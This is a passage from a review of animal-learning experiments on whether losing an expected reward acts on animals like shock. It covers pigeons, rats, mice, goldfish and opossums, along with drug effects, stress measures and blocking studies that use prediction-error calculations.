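Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons differed too. They simulated the birds with a computer model that combines two learning systems. One system learns which actions lead to food, so it favors not pecking. The other gives value to objects that have come before food, so it draws the bird toward the lit key. The simulated bird soon stops pecking if the model relies mostly on the first system, but continues if it relies mostly on the second. The researchers chose the settings by hand to match each group of birds, so the model shows that differences between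 pigeons could explain the conflicting results, but not that they do.

In the model, the light becomes more attractive each time the bird doesn't peck and food arrives, and less attractive each time a peck cancels the food. Pecking therefore weakens the attraction that causes it. Like the rats' frustration, the effect of the penalty depends on how strongly the animal expects food, so it may never become strong enough to stop the pecking permanently.

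The model also contains no punishment. Eating has a positive value and losing the food has a value of zero, yet the simulated birds learn to prefer the harmless key. Pigeons could therefore switch keys because one is a better way to get food, without finding the omission unpleasant.

These experiments did not include a group in which pecks led to shock. Solomon found that the effectiveness of punishment varied greatly with the kind of behavior punished, so these pecks might have been hard to stop with shock as well. The results show that omission can be a weak deterrent, but not that it is weaker than shock for the same response.

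### Training with one event and testing with the other

Researchers can also compare omission with shock by testing whether experience with one prepares an animal for the other. Brown and Wagner (1964) trained some rats to run for food that was sometimes missing, and others to run for food that sometimes came with a shock. They then tested how long the rats kept running after the food stopped or when they were punished. Experience with either event made the rats more persistent when they faced the other.

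In *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, Linden (1976) notes that researchers took this transfer as a sign that fear and anticipatory frustration have similar functions. He tested how the transfer from shock to missing food depends on the strength and frequency of the shock. After four days of constant reward, rats made six runs a day for ten days. On two, three or four of each day's runs, depending on their group, they either found no food or received a shock of 150 or 175 volts just after picking up the food. The shock lasted a tenth of a second, and the shocked rats kept their food pellet. Each of these nine groups had eight rats, and twelve control rats had food on every run and no shocks. Linden then removed the food for all rats for ten days.

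All nine groups kept running longer than the controls. The table ranks them by persistence, with 1 as the most persistent.

| Runs with the event, out of six per day | Food missing | 150-volt shock | 175-volt shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

More frequent omission made the rats more persistent, while more frequent strong shock made them less persistent. With weaker shock, they persisted most at the middle frequency. Linden suggested that the rats had learned to run while afraid, and that this helped most when the fear resembled the frustration they later felt when the food was gone. In this account, moderate fear was the closest match, and stronger fear was too different.

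The results are less favorable to some other accounts. Under Capaldi's theory, rats punished on more runs should have persisted longer because they had more chances to learn that food can follow a bad outcome, but the rats with the most shocks were not the most persistent. The amount of disruption during training also cannot easily explain all the results. Two groups that received shocks on three runs a day slowed down and recovered in much the same way, yet the group with 150-volt shocks ranked third in persistence and the one with 175-volt shocks ranked eighth.

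Linden's explanation has its own difficulty. If missing food is usually less unpleasant than punishment, the mildest shock schedule should have been the best match, but it ranked only seventh. Linden suggested that losing food is especially unpleasant for rats that have always received it, even on the runs when they were shocked, so they would be more frustrated in extinction than rats that had often found the cup empty. This is possible, but he did not measure the rats' frustration separately.

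Running speeds during training allow suppression to be compared more directly, and by this measure missing food did not act like the stronger shocks. Rats that found no food on up to four of six runs ran as fast as the controls. Five of the six shock groups ran slower than the controls over the first five days, even though they received food on every run.

Missing food did not act like a very weak shock either. In an earlier experiment, Linden had found that a 125-volt shock neither slowed the rats during training nor made them more persistent afterwards. He argued that a shock has to disrupt running before a rat can learn to run despite it. But missing food did not visibly disrupt running in his 1976 experiment, and it produced the most persistent group of all. The nearest match was the 150-volt shock on two runs a day, which barely slowed the rats and made them somewhat persistent, but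 less so than any of the groups with missing food.

Omission's advantage over shock may come partly from its similarity to extinction rather than from its unpleasantness. A rat that has often found an empty cup has already experienced something like extinction, while a rat that has always found food, with or without a shock, faces a bigger change when the food disappears. Persistence in extinction is therefore not a fair way to compare omission with shock.

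### Gray's single state

Jeffrey Gray proposed that fear equals frustration, rather than merely resembling it. TCU dates this hypothesis to a 1971 book. In a 1979 chapter, Gray argued that learned fear and anticipatory frustration are functionally equivalent in animals and can be regarded as a single state, anxiety. He based his case partly on the effects of sedative drugs.

This hypothesis concerns what an animal feels or does in anticipation of an event, so the events themselves can have different effects. A rat could learn the same reaction to a warning of shock and a warning of an empty cup, even if only the shock causes pain.

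Wagner's position differed from Gray's. His 1969 chapter was titled *Frustrative nonreward: A variety of punishment?*, and Linden cites him for the view that nonreward is less aversive than punishment by shock. Missing food could be a punisher without causing the same state as shock, just as a bitter taste and a loud noise might both punish a response. Wagner's claim therefore needs less evidence than Gray's. The hurdle experiments support Wagner's claim well but Gray's only a little, since an animal might escape from many different unpleasant states.

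Transfer supports Gray's argument more strongly. Rats that learn to run while afraid also run longer while frustrated, which is easy to explain if fear and frustration are the same state. But Amsel's general theory of persistence offers another explanation, that a rat that keeps running through one kind of disruption can become more persistent through others. Fear and frustration would then only need to have in common that they interrupt what the rat is doing.

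Linden considered his results consistent with Amsel's theory, although they also suggest that the strength of the shock matters beyond the disruption it visibly causes. They do not establish that fear and frustration are the same emotion, because the two could be similarly intense, and so provide similar cues, while still being different. A useful test would be to train rats to run through a harmless but distracting noise. If this made them as persistent in extinction as a moderate shock did, the transfer would no longer be a reason to think that frustration is a form of fear.

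The frustration effect in the double runway raises a similar problem. Lange (1973), in *Motivational Properties of Frustrative Nonreward, Conflict Involving Nonreward*, tested whether conflict could produce the effect without missing food. He divided the first goal box into two chambers and taught some rats that a cue meant food. He then made these rats choose between two chambers that both had the cue, and rewarded either choice.

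In Lange's first experiment, the comparison between groups did not support his prediction, though some comparisons within groups did. He suspected that the rats had experienced conflict and missing food during training, so in a second experiment he always guided them to the chamber with food. This time, rats that had to choose between the two good chambers ran faster in the next alley, much as frustrated rats did. The increase developed only with practice.

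Lange's result doesn't rule out every aversive explanation, because having to choose might be slightly unpleasant. But those rats had lost no food and received no shock. If they can show the same increase in speed, then seeing it after both omission and shock is not enough to show that the two events put a rat in the same state.

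## Sugar water suddenly made weaker

Besides running speed, researchers have measured stress hormones, sensitivity to pain and the effects of drugs. Much of this work uses a simple procedure in which they weaken a rat's sugar water.

### A smaller reward and no punisher

*Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* (Daniel, 2025) describes the standard procedure. One group of rats can drink a 32 percent sucrose solution for five minutes a day for ten days, then a 4 percent solution for five more days. A control group gets the 4 percent solution from the start. After the switch, the first group drinks less than the control group, even though both now have the same solution, and usually takes three to five days to recover. Researchers call this effect successive negative contrast. A switch to 2 percent can also produce it.

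The effect was known long before this procedure. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes a 1928 experiment in which Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash and then gave them sunflower seeds instead. They ran more slowly than rats that had always received seeds. In another experiment that year, monkeys that expected a banana but found lettuce refused the lettuce, which they would normally eat. According to Green and colleagues, some became aggressive toward the experimenter.

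The sucrose procedure includes no punisher. Even the weak sugar water is a reward, and the control rats drink it every day. The other rats are switched to it from a stronger solution and lose only part of their reward, so if they find it unpleasant, it must be because they have had something better. Unlike a rat that stops running to an empty cup, a rat that leaves weak sugar water gives up a reward it could have had.

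The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not by itself predict that the switched rats will drink less than the controls. Suppose the strong solution has a value of 1 and the weak one a value of 0.4, and that each session removes half of the prediction error. After the switch, the rat's expectation falls from 1 to 0.70, then 0.55, then 0.48. It approaches 0.4 but never goes below it. If drinking simply followed this expectation, the switched rats would drink more than the controls until the two groups met. The rule can explain why they drink less only if the error has some further effect, such as Amsel's primary frustration.

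But rats can drink less without being distressed. They also drink less of a 4 percent solution when they have learned that a 32 percent solution will follow it a few minutes later. In this case they have lost nothing, and anti-anxiety drugs do not change their behavior. Showing that the switch to a weaker solution is aversive therefore takes other evidence.

### Signs of stress and pain

*Reward Loss as Psychological Pain* (Papini, Wood and colleagues, 2006) reviews evidence that the switch affects the body much as other stressors do. Rats have more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood after the second session with the weak solution, though not after the first. The hormone may also slow recovery from the loss. When Bentosela and colleagues injected rats with corticosterone just after the first session, the rats took longer to recover. The injection had no such effect on rats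 switched from 8 to 4 percent, a much smaller drop.

Other sources of stress or pain, such as restraint or a painful injection of formalin, make the contrast larger. *Long-term changes in cognitive bias and coping response*, a small experiment, found that rats exposed to unpredictable stress in adolescence later reacted more strongly to a reduced reward, although they had licked at a normal rate before the reduction. These results suggest that the loss adds to other kinds of distress. They do not show that it is the same kind of distress, since a rat in pain might react more strongly to anything unwelcome.

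The loss also changes how rats respond to pain. Mustaca and Papini put rats on a hot plate right after a session with the weak solution. The rats were less sensitive to the heat after the second session but not the first. One explanation is that the loss makes the brain release its own opioids, which dull pain.

The effects of drugs that act on opioid receptors fit this explanation. In experiments by Rowan and Flaherty, morphine at 2, 4 or 8 milligrams per kilogram slightly but reliably reduced the contrast without changing how much the control rats drank. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished this effect. Naloxone by itself made the contrast larger and recovery slower, so the rats' own opioids probably reduce their reaction to the loss. U-50,488H, an opioid drug that acts mainly on a different type of receptor from morphine, instead increased the contrast in later sessions when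 rats received it after the first session.

Papini and colleagues therefore proposed that "physical pain = psychological pain." They called the equals sign a heuristic to encourage research and did not expect the two to be identical. A missing reward gives the animal nothing to sense, so any similarity to physical pain must be in the unpleasantness. The drug results are not specific to pain, because opioids also affect how much animals enjoy sweet tastes. The control rats drank steadily, which makes a change in enjoyment a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

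A rat startles more at a loud noise if it has just seen a signal for shock. Papini and colleagues cite an experiment by Wagner in which a cue paired with the surprising loss of a reward also increased the startle. This is better evidence of fear than faster running, because startling does not bring the rat any closer to food.

### Drugs that work only the second time

The most informative drug results depend on when the rat receives the drug. The table shows what happened to the contrast when experimenters gave the drug before the first or second session with the weak solution.

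| Drug | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepines, such as chlordiazepoxide | No reduction | Smaller contrast |
| Alcohol | No reduction | Smaller contrast |
| Barbiturates | Smaller contrast | Smaller contrast |
| Morphine | Smaller contrast | Smaller contrast |
| DPDPE, which activates delta opioid receptors | Smaller contrast | No measurable effect |
| Naltrindole, which blocks delta opioid receptors | Larger contrast | No effect |

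Doctors prescribe benzodiazepines for anxiety. If the drugs worked by making rats hungrier or sugar tastier, they should have increased drinking in the first session too. So something about the rat's situation must change between the two sessions.

Papini and colleagues explain the change with Amsel's theory. In the first session, the rat expects the strong solution but tastes the weak one. This causes primary frustration, which the rat begins to associate with the chamber and the drinking tube. When the rat returns the next day, the tube makes it expect both sugar and frustration, so it is in conflict between approaching the tube and avoiding it. A benzodiazepine may weaken the tendency to avoid the tube, which leaves the rat freer to drink. In the first session, this learned tendency has barely formed, so the drug has little to weaken.

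Further experiments from Charles Flaherty's laboratory support this account. Benzodiazepines did work in the first session if the rats had more time with the weak solution or had already gone through several cycles of strong and weak solutions. The drugs seem to work only after a rat has learned to expect disappointment, regardless of the session.

The same class of drugs also reduces learned fear. Midazolam makes rats freeze less in a place where they have received shocks, and diazepam reduces the extra startle that a signal for shock produces. These drugs therefore weaken learned reactions to both loss and shock, as Gray's hypothesis predicts. But they might weaken avoidance in any conflict, in which case they would have both effects even if fear and anticipatory frustration were different states.

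The rat's reaction to its first encounter with the weaker solution looks less like anxiety. The encounter does not raise corticosterone or dull pain, and benzodiazepines do not reduce the reaction. A strong shock, by contrast, raises stress hormones the first time an animal receives it. Most of the resemblance to stress appears only when the rat returns to a place where it has already found the weaker solution. The first session may be too short for these effects to appear, since it lasts five minutes and the rat needs some of that time to discover the change.

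Papini and colleagues instead liken this first reaction to pain, partly because drugs that act on delta opioid receptors change it. This comparison is uncertain too, because the experiments do not show whether DPDPE makes the first disappointment less unpleasant or prevents the rat from learning to associate the disappointment with the tube.

Rats also chose to take such drugs themselves in experiments by Manzo and colleagues. For two hours after each session, they could drink either water or a drug solution. After the switch from 32 to 4 percent sucrose, they drank more alcohol or chlordiazepoxide, while rats without a switch did not. Alcohol contains calories that could make up for the missing sugar, but chlordiazepoxide does not. The simplest explanation is that the drug relieved something unpleasant. If so, the switch met part of Solomon's definition of punishment in an unusual way, because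 the rats acted to reduce its effects rather than to escape it.

### Where loss and threat differ

Papini and colleagues report that lesions of the hippocampus impair a rat's ability to learn that a place or a signal means shock. The lesions also weaken contrast when experimenters measure how fast rats run to a reduced reward, but not when they measure how much the rats drink. Fear and contrast in drinking must therefore depend on partly different mechanisms.

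Naik, Ma and colleagues (2023) also found a difference in young mice. In *A New Behavioral Paradigm for Frustrative Nonreward in Juvenile Mice*, they trained thirsty mice on a closed track with a water spout at each end. A mouse earned a drop of water whenever it poked one end and then the other. After three days of training, control mice still received water for every correct poke, while the others received it for only 50% of correct pokes on day four and 20% on day five. These mice lost whole rewards, whereas the rats were given weaker sugar water.

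The mice that lost rewards ran faster and visited the spouts more often, and they later covered more ground in an open box. When the researchers put a smaller, unfamiliar mouse into their home cage, these mice attacked it sooner and more often than the controls did. The females attacked too, although females of this strain are not usually aggressive in this test.

They did not seem more anxious. Anxious mice tend to avoid exposed places, but these mice spent as much time as the controls in the center of the open box, on the open parts of a raised maze and in the lit half of a two-part box. They also did no worse on two tests meant to measure depression-like behavior.

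This makes the state look more like anger than fear, but the experiment can't fully compare it with the response to a threat. Naik and colleagues did not test a group that had received shocks, so the experiment doesn't show how a threat would have changed the same measures. They also ran the tests away from the track, and mice that had learned to dread the track itself might have behaved normally on a raised maze. The control mice had also drunk more water. Thirst is an unlikely cause, because mice that were only thirsty did not move more or become more aggressive, but Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the total amount of reward may still matter.

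Aggression is not a reliable sign of reward loss. Mustaca and colleagues found that rats became less aggressive after a reduction in reward, and painful shocks can make several kinds of mammal attack. Pigeons, however, readily peck at a stuffed pigeon during periods without food but do not seem to attack it when they receive shocks, according to Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019) in *Avian Emotions*. If missing food were only a milder form of shock, one would expect the opposite.

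### Goldfish, opossums and the origin of frustration

In 2003, Mauricio Papini proposed an evolutionary explanation for the mixture of similarities and differences. In his view, animals can learn two things when a reward shrinks. The first is that the reward has changed, which requires only correcting an expectation. The second is how they react emotionally to the change, which lets them anticipate frustration. Papini thought all vertebrates can learn the first but only mammals can learn the second.

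In later work, he and his colleagues suggested that frustration evolved when existing fear mechanisms took on a new function in early mammals. These animals probably needed a lot of energy for their active lives and relatively large brains, so it would have helped them to leave an exhausted food source quickly and search elsewhere. Frustration could have broken their attachment to the old place. If this hypothesis is right, fear and reward loss should activate many of the same genes, which researchers have only begun to identify.

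It also predicts that some animals should learn from shock but show no contrast, and goldfish seem to be an example. In 1967, Lowes and Bitterman reduced the reward of trained goldfish and found no contrast, and later goldfish experiments also found none. Goldfish adjust to the smaller reward slowly or not at all, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts, and don't perform worse than fish that have always received it.

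Yet goldfish learn to avoid shock by swimming to another compartment when a signal comes on, even with only one trial a day. With trials that far apart, any immediate aftereffect of the last shock should have worn off, so the fish must be responding to what they learned about the signal. This learning depends on a part of the fish brain that corresponds to areas of the mammalian amygdala, which is important for fear.

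Toads also learn avoidance but show no contrast. Pigeons can also learn to avoid shock, and in experiments with one trial a day, they do not show contrast when they start getting less food. Turtles have shown no contrast either. The mammals that do show contrast include sheep, fallow deer and dogs, according to *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs*.

They also include two species of opossum. Opossums are marsupials, whose ancestors separated from those of rats more than 100 million years ago, so if both groups inherited frustration, it must be at least that old. Papini and Ramallo (1990), in *Primary Frustration in the Red Opossum (Lutreolina crassicaudata)*, also looked for Amsel's frustration effect. Four red opossums ran to one arm of a Y-shaped maze for a ball of meat, then ran back to the start. On some days, the experimenters left out the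 meat after the first two trials.

The opossums ran back faster without the meat in sessions 10 and 20, but not in session 2, when they had just resumed training after a 15-week break. If eating simply slowed them down, they should have run back faster without the meat in session 2 as well. The difference was also absent in session 30, perhaps because the animals were already running as fast as they could or had learned to anticipate days without meat. The pattern resembles the one in rats, although the sample was small, with four animals from one litter.

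If goldfish learn to fear shock but are never frustrated by losing an expected reward, loss and punishment cannot be equivalent for every animal. Fear and frustration could still be closely related in mammals, as Papini's hypothesis implies.

### Were the tests equal?

The comparison between shock and food in goldfish is unequal. An experimenter can make a shock as strong as the animal can safely bear, but the effect of losing food is limited by how much the animal valued it. Goldfish use less energy than rats and might not mind eating less for a while. A fairer test would first measure how hard the fish will work to get the larger reward and to avoid the shock, then use a reward and a shock that motivate them about equally. It would also let them escape from a place where expected food was missing, as Daly did with rats.

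Whether an animal shows contrast can also depend on what is measured. Papini and colleagues note that the same rats can show contrast in how much they drink but not in how fast they run to the reward. A rat could therefore be frustrated and still fail a contrast test. This cannot explain all the goldfish results, because goldfish have failed both kinds of test, but it does make the pigeon results harder to interpret. The experiments that found contrast in starlings lowered the quality of the food and measured eating, while those that found none in pigeons reduced the amount of food and measured how the birds worked for it. The different results may reflect a difference between the species or only between the methods. Davies, Nicol and Radford (2015) call the evidence outside mammals equivocal in *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*.

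The clearest example of a misleading failed test comes from mice. Daniel used the standard rat procedure on 64 mice, giving them 32, 16, 4 or 2 percent sucrose for ten days and then switching those on the two stronger solutions to 4 or 2 percent. The switched mice did not drink less than the controls in any session, and in two sessions they drank more. Daniel also knew of at least three unpublished failures in other laboratories.

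Naik and colleagues found that mice of the same strain as Daniel's ran faster and became more aggressive when expected water did not come. This suggests that mice can be frustrated, although the reasoning used for goldfish would imply that they cannot. The switch to a weaker solution may have been only a small loss for Daniel's mice. They had drunk about the same amount of every solution before the switch, and he had found in a pilot study that many mice did not take to the strongest one.

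Sucrose has also produced positive results in mice, though Daniel disputes them. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, mice that were switched from 32 to 4 percent sucrose licked in shorter bursts than mice that had always had the weak solution. Daniel thinks the researchers made a false positive more likely by averaging each mouse's results over several sessions. This seems too harsh, since averaging is an ordinary way to reduce noise and does not by itself create a difference between groups. He argues more convincingly that such a procedure is less practical than the one for rats.

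Some fish also react to a missing reward in ways that resemble frustration. *Positive effects of bubbles as a feeding predictor on behaviour*, a study of farmed trout, notes that salmon and their relatives often become more active and aggressive when expected food does not arrive. This counts against the simple view that only mammals get frustrated. But the fish could be more active because they are searching for the food, and hungry fish might fight because they are competing for it.

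Honey bees are a bigger problem for the hypothesis because they show contrast itself. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* describes experiments in which bees interrupted their feeding after a feeder became worse but not after it became better, so they were not just reacting to a change. In *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness*, bees also responded more strongly to a loss of reward than to an equal gain. Bees and mammals could have evolved frustration separately, or contrast might not require frustration.

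The second possibility is serious because researchers have explained contrast in bees at the sensory level. A strong solution might make a weak one taste weaker for a while, without any disappointment. This would not easily explain the results with rats. Rats taste the two solutions a day apart, and a benzodiazepine makes them drink more of the weak one only after they have had some experience of the loss. But the possibility of a sensory explanation means that contrast alone is poor evidence that an animal finds losing a reward aversive.

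## A cue for no food that blocks learning about shock

Running speed, drinking and stress hormones show how an animal reacts to a loss. Researchers have also tested whether a cue for missing food can replace a cue for shock when a rat learns about a new cue.

### Konorski's two systems

These experiments grew out of a theory that Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, published in 1967. He proposed that a cue becomes linked separately to the sensory features of its US and to the emotion that the US produces.

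Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe the two kinds of conditioning that result. Links to the sensory features produce consummatory responses suited to the particular unconditioned stimulus, such as chewing when food is coming. More general preparatory responses come from links to the affect. For example, cues for food and water both make a rat approach, while cues for a shock to the feet or near the eye both make an animal withdraw.

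In Konorski's theory, all appetitive USs act on one system and all aversive USs act on another, and each system inhibits the other. A food cue should therefore reduce fear, and a shock cue should reduce the attraction of food. Researchers have tested this by reversing the meaning of a single cue. The theory also has a less obvious consequence for inhibitors.

In a 1979 chapter, Anthony Dickinson and M. F. Dearing used the two systems to explain how inhibitors work. As Westbrook summarizes their model, a cue that food will be omitted excites the aversive system, causing frustration. The aversive system then inhibits the appetitive one, so the rat is less drawn to the food cup. A cue that shock will be omitted excites the appetitive system, which brings relief and reduces fear.

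The model therefore predicts that a no-food cue will act like a shock cue, and that a safety cue, which signals no shock, will act like a food cue, but only in their emotional effects. A no-food cue has no link to the physical sensation of shock, so it need not produce the responses specific to shock.

### The prediction in numbers

The prediction becomes exact if food and shock share a single scale, with food at +1 and shock at −1. In ordinary blocking, a tone that already predicts shock, with a value of −1, accompanies a new light with a value of 0, and the same shock follows:

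error = −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0

Suppose the tone has never come before a shock but has signaled that expected food would not arrive, which has brought its value to −1. The experimenter then presents the tone with the light and gives the rat its first shock. On a single scale, the error is again −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, so the rat should learn nothing about the light, even though nothing had warned it of a shock. If food and shock have separate scales, the rat should come to fear the light as usual.

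Blocking by a cue trained with a different US is called transreinforcer blocking. Superconditioning is the opposite effect, in which an earlier cue makes the animal learn more about a new one. The table shows the error on the first trial when each kind of earlier cue accompanies a new cue or one the rat already fears (value −1).

| Earlier cue signals | Its value | New cue, then shock | New cue, then food | Feared cue, then nothing |
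|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| No food | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Shock | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| No shock | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for no food and shock are identical, as are those for food and no shock. Real cues will rarely have values of exactly 1, so blocking and superconditioning should usually be partial.

The table doesn't show how much the rat finally learns, because the earlier cue also changes from trial to trial. Suppose both cues have a learning rate of 0.2. After four shocks, the new cue would have these values:

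| Companion of the new cue | After four shocks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Food cue | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| None | −0.59 | −1.00 |
| Neutral cue | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| No-food cue | 0 | 0 |

When a new cue and a neutral cue are paired with shock together, the neutral cue takes up half of the learning. Animals should therefore always come to fear a new cue more when it is trained with a food cue than when it is trained with a neutral one. With enough training, though, they should fear it no more than if it had been the only cue paired with shock. An experiment that compares the food cue only with a neutral cue can't show that the food cue raised fear of the new cue above its normal level.

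### Blocking between different USs

Blocking experiments can test whether animals treat two ordinary punishers alike, as well as whether they treat missing food like shock. In 1974, Bakal, Johnson and Rescorla taught rats that a cue predicted shock, then paired that cue and a new one with a loud, startling noise. The shock cue blocked learning about the new cue. Laurent and colleagues argue that because the noise and the shock have little in common except being aversive, the cues must have been competing to predict the aversive affect.

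Similar blocking occurs with rewards. Burton and Balleine describe an experiment by Ganesan and Pearce with hungry and thirsty rats. A cue that had predicted water reduced what the rats learned about a new cue when both cues came before food, and a cue that had predicted food had the same effect when both cues came before water. Rescorla later found blocking between food pellets and sugar water, but this result is weaker evidence for a general appetitive system because both rewards can satisfy hunger.

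These results are hard to explain if a rat keeps an entirely separate prediction for each US. But they concern events of the same affective class, so losing food could still have nothing to do with the aversive system.

### Food cues that strengthen fear

In 1977, Dickinson tested how learning about food affects later learning about shock. One group of rats heard a noise that predicted food pellets, while another received noise and food at largely unrelated times. Both groups then received shocks after the noise and a light were presented together. When the light later came on as the rats pressed a lever for food, it suppressed pressing more in the first group.

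In *Blocking and enhancement of fear conditioning by appetitive CSs*, Goodman and Fowler (1983) thought this evidence uncertain. The food cue increased fear compared with the randomly presented noise, but not compared with a noise presented without food. Dickinson also found no sign that a no-food cue blocked fear compared with these controls. In a second experiment, rats learned more fear with a food cue than with a no-food cue, but without a neutral control, it was unclear which cue was responsible.

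Westbrook's experiments showed the same effect on freezing, a more direct sign of fear. In the first experiment, 16 moderately hungry rats received sugar water during one light but not during another. Each rat then received four shocks while a new tone sounded together with one of the lights. When the tone came on alone the next day, rats that had heard it with the sugar light froze more than rats that had heard it with the other light.

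The comparison is imperfect because the other light had signaled no sugar and might have become an inhibitor. If it did, the difference could come from superconditioning by the sugar light, blocking by the other light, or both. The theory predicts either effect, but the experiment can't separate them. Westbrook also notes that nobody had shown that the tone became more frightening than it would have if it alone had been paired with shock. A study that used a safety cue to produce superconditioning had found no such difference, though the calculation above shows that the difference might be temporary.

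In another experiment, 16 rats learned to fear the tone. They then heard it 24 times without shock, with the sugar light for some rats and the other light for the rest. The sugar light reduced freezing while it was on. But when the tone later came on alone, the rats that had seen the sugar light froze more than the others, so that light had protected their fear from extinction. If food and shock share a single scale, the food cue at +1 and the feared tone at −1 sum to 0, so a trial without shock produces no prediction error and the rat learns nothing new.

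The sugar light strengthened learning about the tone when shocks came and weakened it when they stopped. This is difficult to explain by attention alone, because if the light had distracted the rats from the tone, they should have learned less about it in both cases.

### Replacing a shock cue with a no-food cue

Superconditioning shows that a cue for food affects learning about shock. A cue for no food tests equivalence more directly, and Goodman and Fowler used one in two experiments with 24 rats each. In each experiment, eight rats saw a flashing light five seconds before food, eight saw it only when food was not about to arrive, and eight received food without the light.

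After eight days, the rats went to a different chamber, where they could drink from a tube. Once a day, a clicker sounded for 20 seconds, the light flashed for the last five, and then a shock came. Goodman and Fowler measured the rats' fear of the clicker by how much it reduced licking before the light came on. They divided the number of licks during the clicker by the total during the clicker and an equal period before it. A score of 0.5 means the clicker did not reduce licking, and 0 means the rat stopped licking completely.

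All the groups became afraid at about the same rate. They differed only when the clicker and light continued without shock. The table gives the average scores during this extinction phase.

| What the light had signaled | After 0.5-milliampere shocks | After 1-milliampere shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Nothing (control) | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| No food | 0.41 | 0.27 |

After the weaker shocks, rats with the food light stayed afraid longer than the controls, but the no-food light made no reliable difference. Goodman and Fowler suggest that weak fear left little room to detect blocking, which is why they ran the second experiment with stronger shocks. In that experiment, rats with the no-food light lost their fear faster than the controls over the last 18 of the 30 extinction trials, while the food light made no reliable difference. However, the researchers chose those 18 trials after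 seeing when the groups separated. Their analysis of all 30 trials is more convincing, and it showed that fear decreased in the predicted order across the three groups.

The light continued to flash during extinction, so it could have changed how quickly the rats lost their fear of the clicker rather than how much fear they had first learned. Westbrook later showed that a food cue can have this effect. Goodman and Fowler thought this unlikely in their experiment because by then the rats in every group were very afraid of the light itself. Either way, the light's history with food affected the rats' fear of the clicker.

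The light was also less familiar to the control rats, which had seen it only a few times before the shocks began. Animals learn less readily about a familiar cue, so a familiar light should have interfered less with learning about the clicker. But the rats for which the familiar light had signaled no food showed less fear of the clicker than the controls, so familiarity can't explain the blocking.

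Other experiments had similar results. Dickinson and Dearing reported in 1979 that a no-food cue reduced fear learning compared with a cue presented at random. Laurent, Balleine and Westbrook (2018), in *Motivational state controls the prediction error in Pavlovian appetitive-aversive interactions*, also found that a cue for the omission of food blocked fear of a second cue presented with it before shock.

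The effect therefore does not depend on a single laboratory. It is good evidence that missing food can at least partly substitute for shock in learning. But blocking might require only that both cues have negative values, so it doesn't show that a no-food cue feels like a shock cue.

### Replacing a food cue with a safety cue

The theory also predicts that a cue for no shock will block learning about food. Dickinson and Dearing reported this effect in the same chapter, and Laurent and colleagues tested it again in 2022.

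In their first experiment, eight rats learned about two cues over six days. One ended with a shock. The other came on five seconds after a shock, when the next was still minutes away, and the rats froze less during it than they had before the shock. The experimenters then paired each cue with a new one and gave a food pellet after each pair, four times a day for two days. When the new cues later came on alone, the rats entered the food cup more often during the one that had accompanied the shock cue.

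This could mean that the shock cue had strengthened learning about food, that the safety cue had weakened it, or both. A second experiment tested these possibilities in two groups of eight rats. One group had a shock cue and the other a safety cue, and both also had a neutral cue that had never come with shock. The cue that accompanied the shock cue produced more food-cup entries than the one that accompanied the neutral cue, which is superconditioning. The cue that accompanied the safety cue produced fewer, which is blocking.

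The rats were not simply transferring their feelings about one cue to its companion, because then the companion of the shock cue would have frightened them and kept them away from the food cup. The idea that a shock cue helps rats learn by arousing them also seems insufficient, because a shock cue blocks new learning when the outcome is another shock.

The neutral cue may not have been quite neutral. The rats froze more during it than just before it, perhaps because it reminded them of the shock sessions. If it was slightly frightening, it could have strengthened learning about the cue paired with it, which would make the safety cue seem to block more than it did. This would not explain the superconditioning, because the shock cue still strengthened learning more than the neutral cue did.

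Rats' choices in a maze fit the same theory. In *Pavlovian aversive to instrumental appetitive transfer*, Fowler, Goodman and Zanich (1977) exposed 96 rats to a burst of noise that predicted shock, predicted no shock or had no relation to shock. The rats then learned to choose between a bright and a dim goal in a T-shaped maze. The noise sounded whenever they entered the correct arm, where they found zero, one, two or four food pellets.

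On average, the rats that found food learned the correct choice fastest if the noise had predicted shock and slowest if it had predicted safety. The shock cue slowed the rats in the correct arm at first, as a punishment might, but this effect soon disappeared. The noise made no difference when there was no food, so the shock cue did not improve choices just by exciting the rats. Fowler and colleagues concluded that food was more surprising after a cue for something bad and less surprising after a cue for something good.

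The amount of food did not change the size of the effect. This puzzled Fowler and colleagues, but it is roughly what we would expect if food and shock are valued on a single scale. If the food is worth λ, the prediction error is λ + 1 with a shock cue at −1 and λ − 1 with a safety cue at +1, so the difference is 2 whatever the value of λ.

Fowler's group had earlier proposed that the shock cue helped because it signaled that something was about to happen. If so, a food cue in the correct arm should also help. Goodman and Fowler report that Zanich and Fowler tested this in 1978 and found that the food cue slowed learning, while the no-food cue sped it up. This supports the explanation based on good and bad outcomes.

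Goodman and Fowler also report that when the cue followed the wrong choice, which led to no food, a shock cue slowed learning and a safety cue sped it up. The shock cue's effect is the counterpart of a no-food cue blocking fear, because a rat that expects something bad is less surprised by missing food and learns less from it. Ordinary punishment doesn't easily explain the slower learning, since a shock cue after a mistake should have discouraged the mistake.

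### Where a no-food cue fails to act like a shock cue

If the absence of expected food activates the same aversive system as shock, a cue for no food should also motivate behavior that a shock cue motivates. Researchers can check this with a transfer test, in which a rat learns about the cue and learns an avoidance response separately, then encounters the cue when it can make the response.

Campese, McCue and colleagues (2013) developed such a test in *Development of an aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer task in rat*. Their rats learned to avoid unsignaled shocks by shuttling between the two sides of a chamber. The rats shuttled more often during a cue that had been paired with shock in separate training. The effect was strongest after some extinction of the avoidance response, when the rats were shuttling about twice a minute before the cue.

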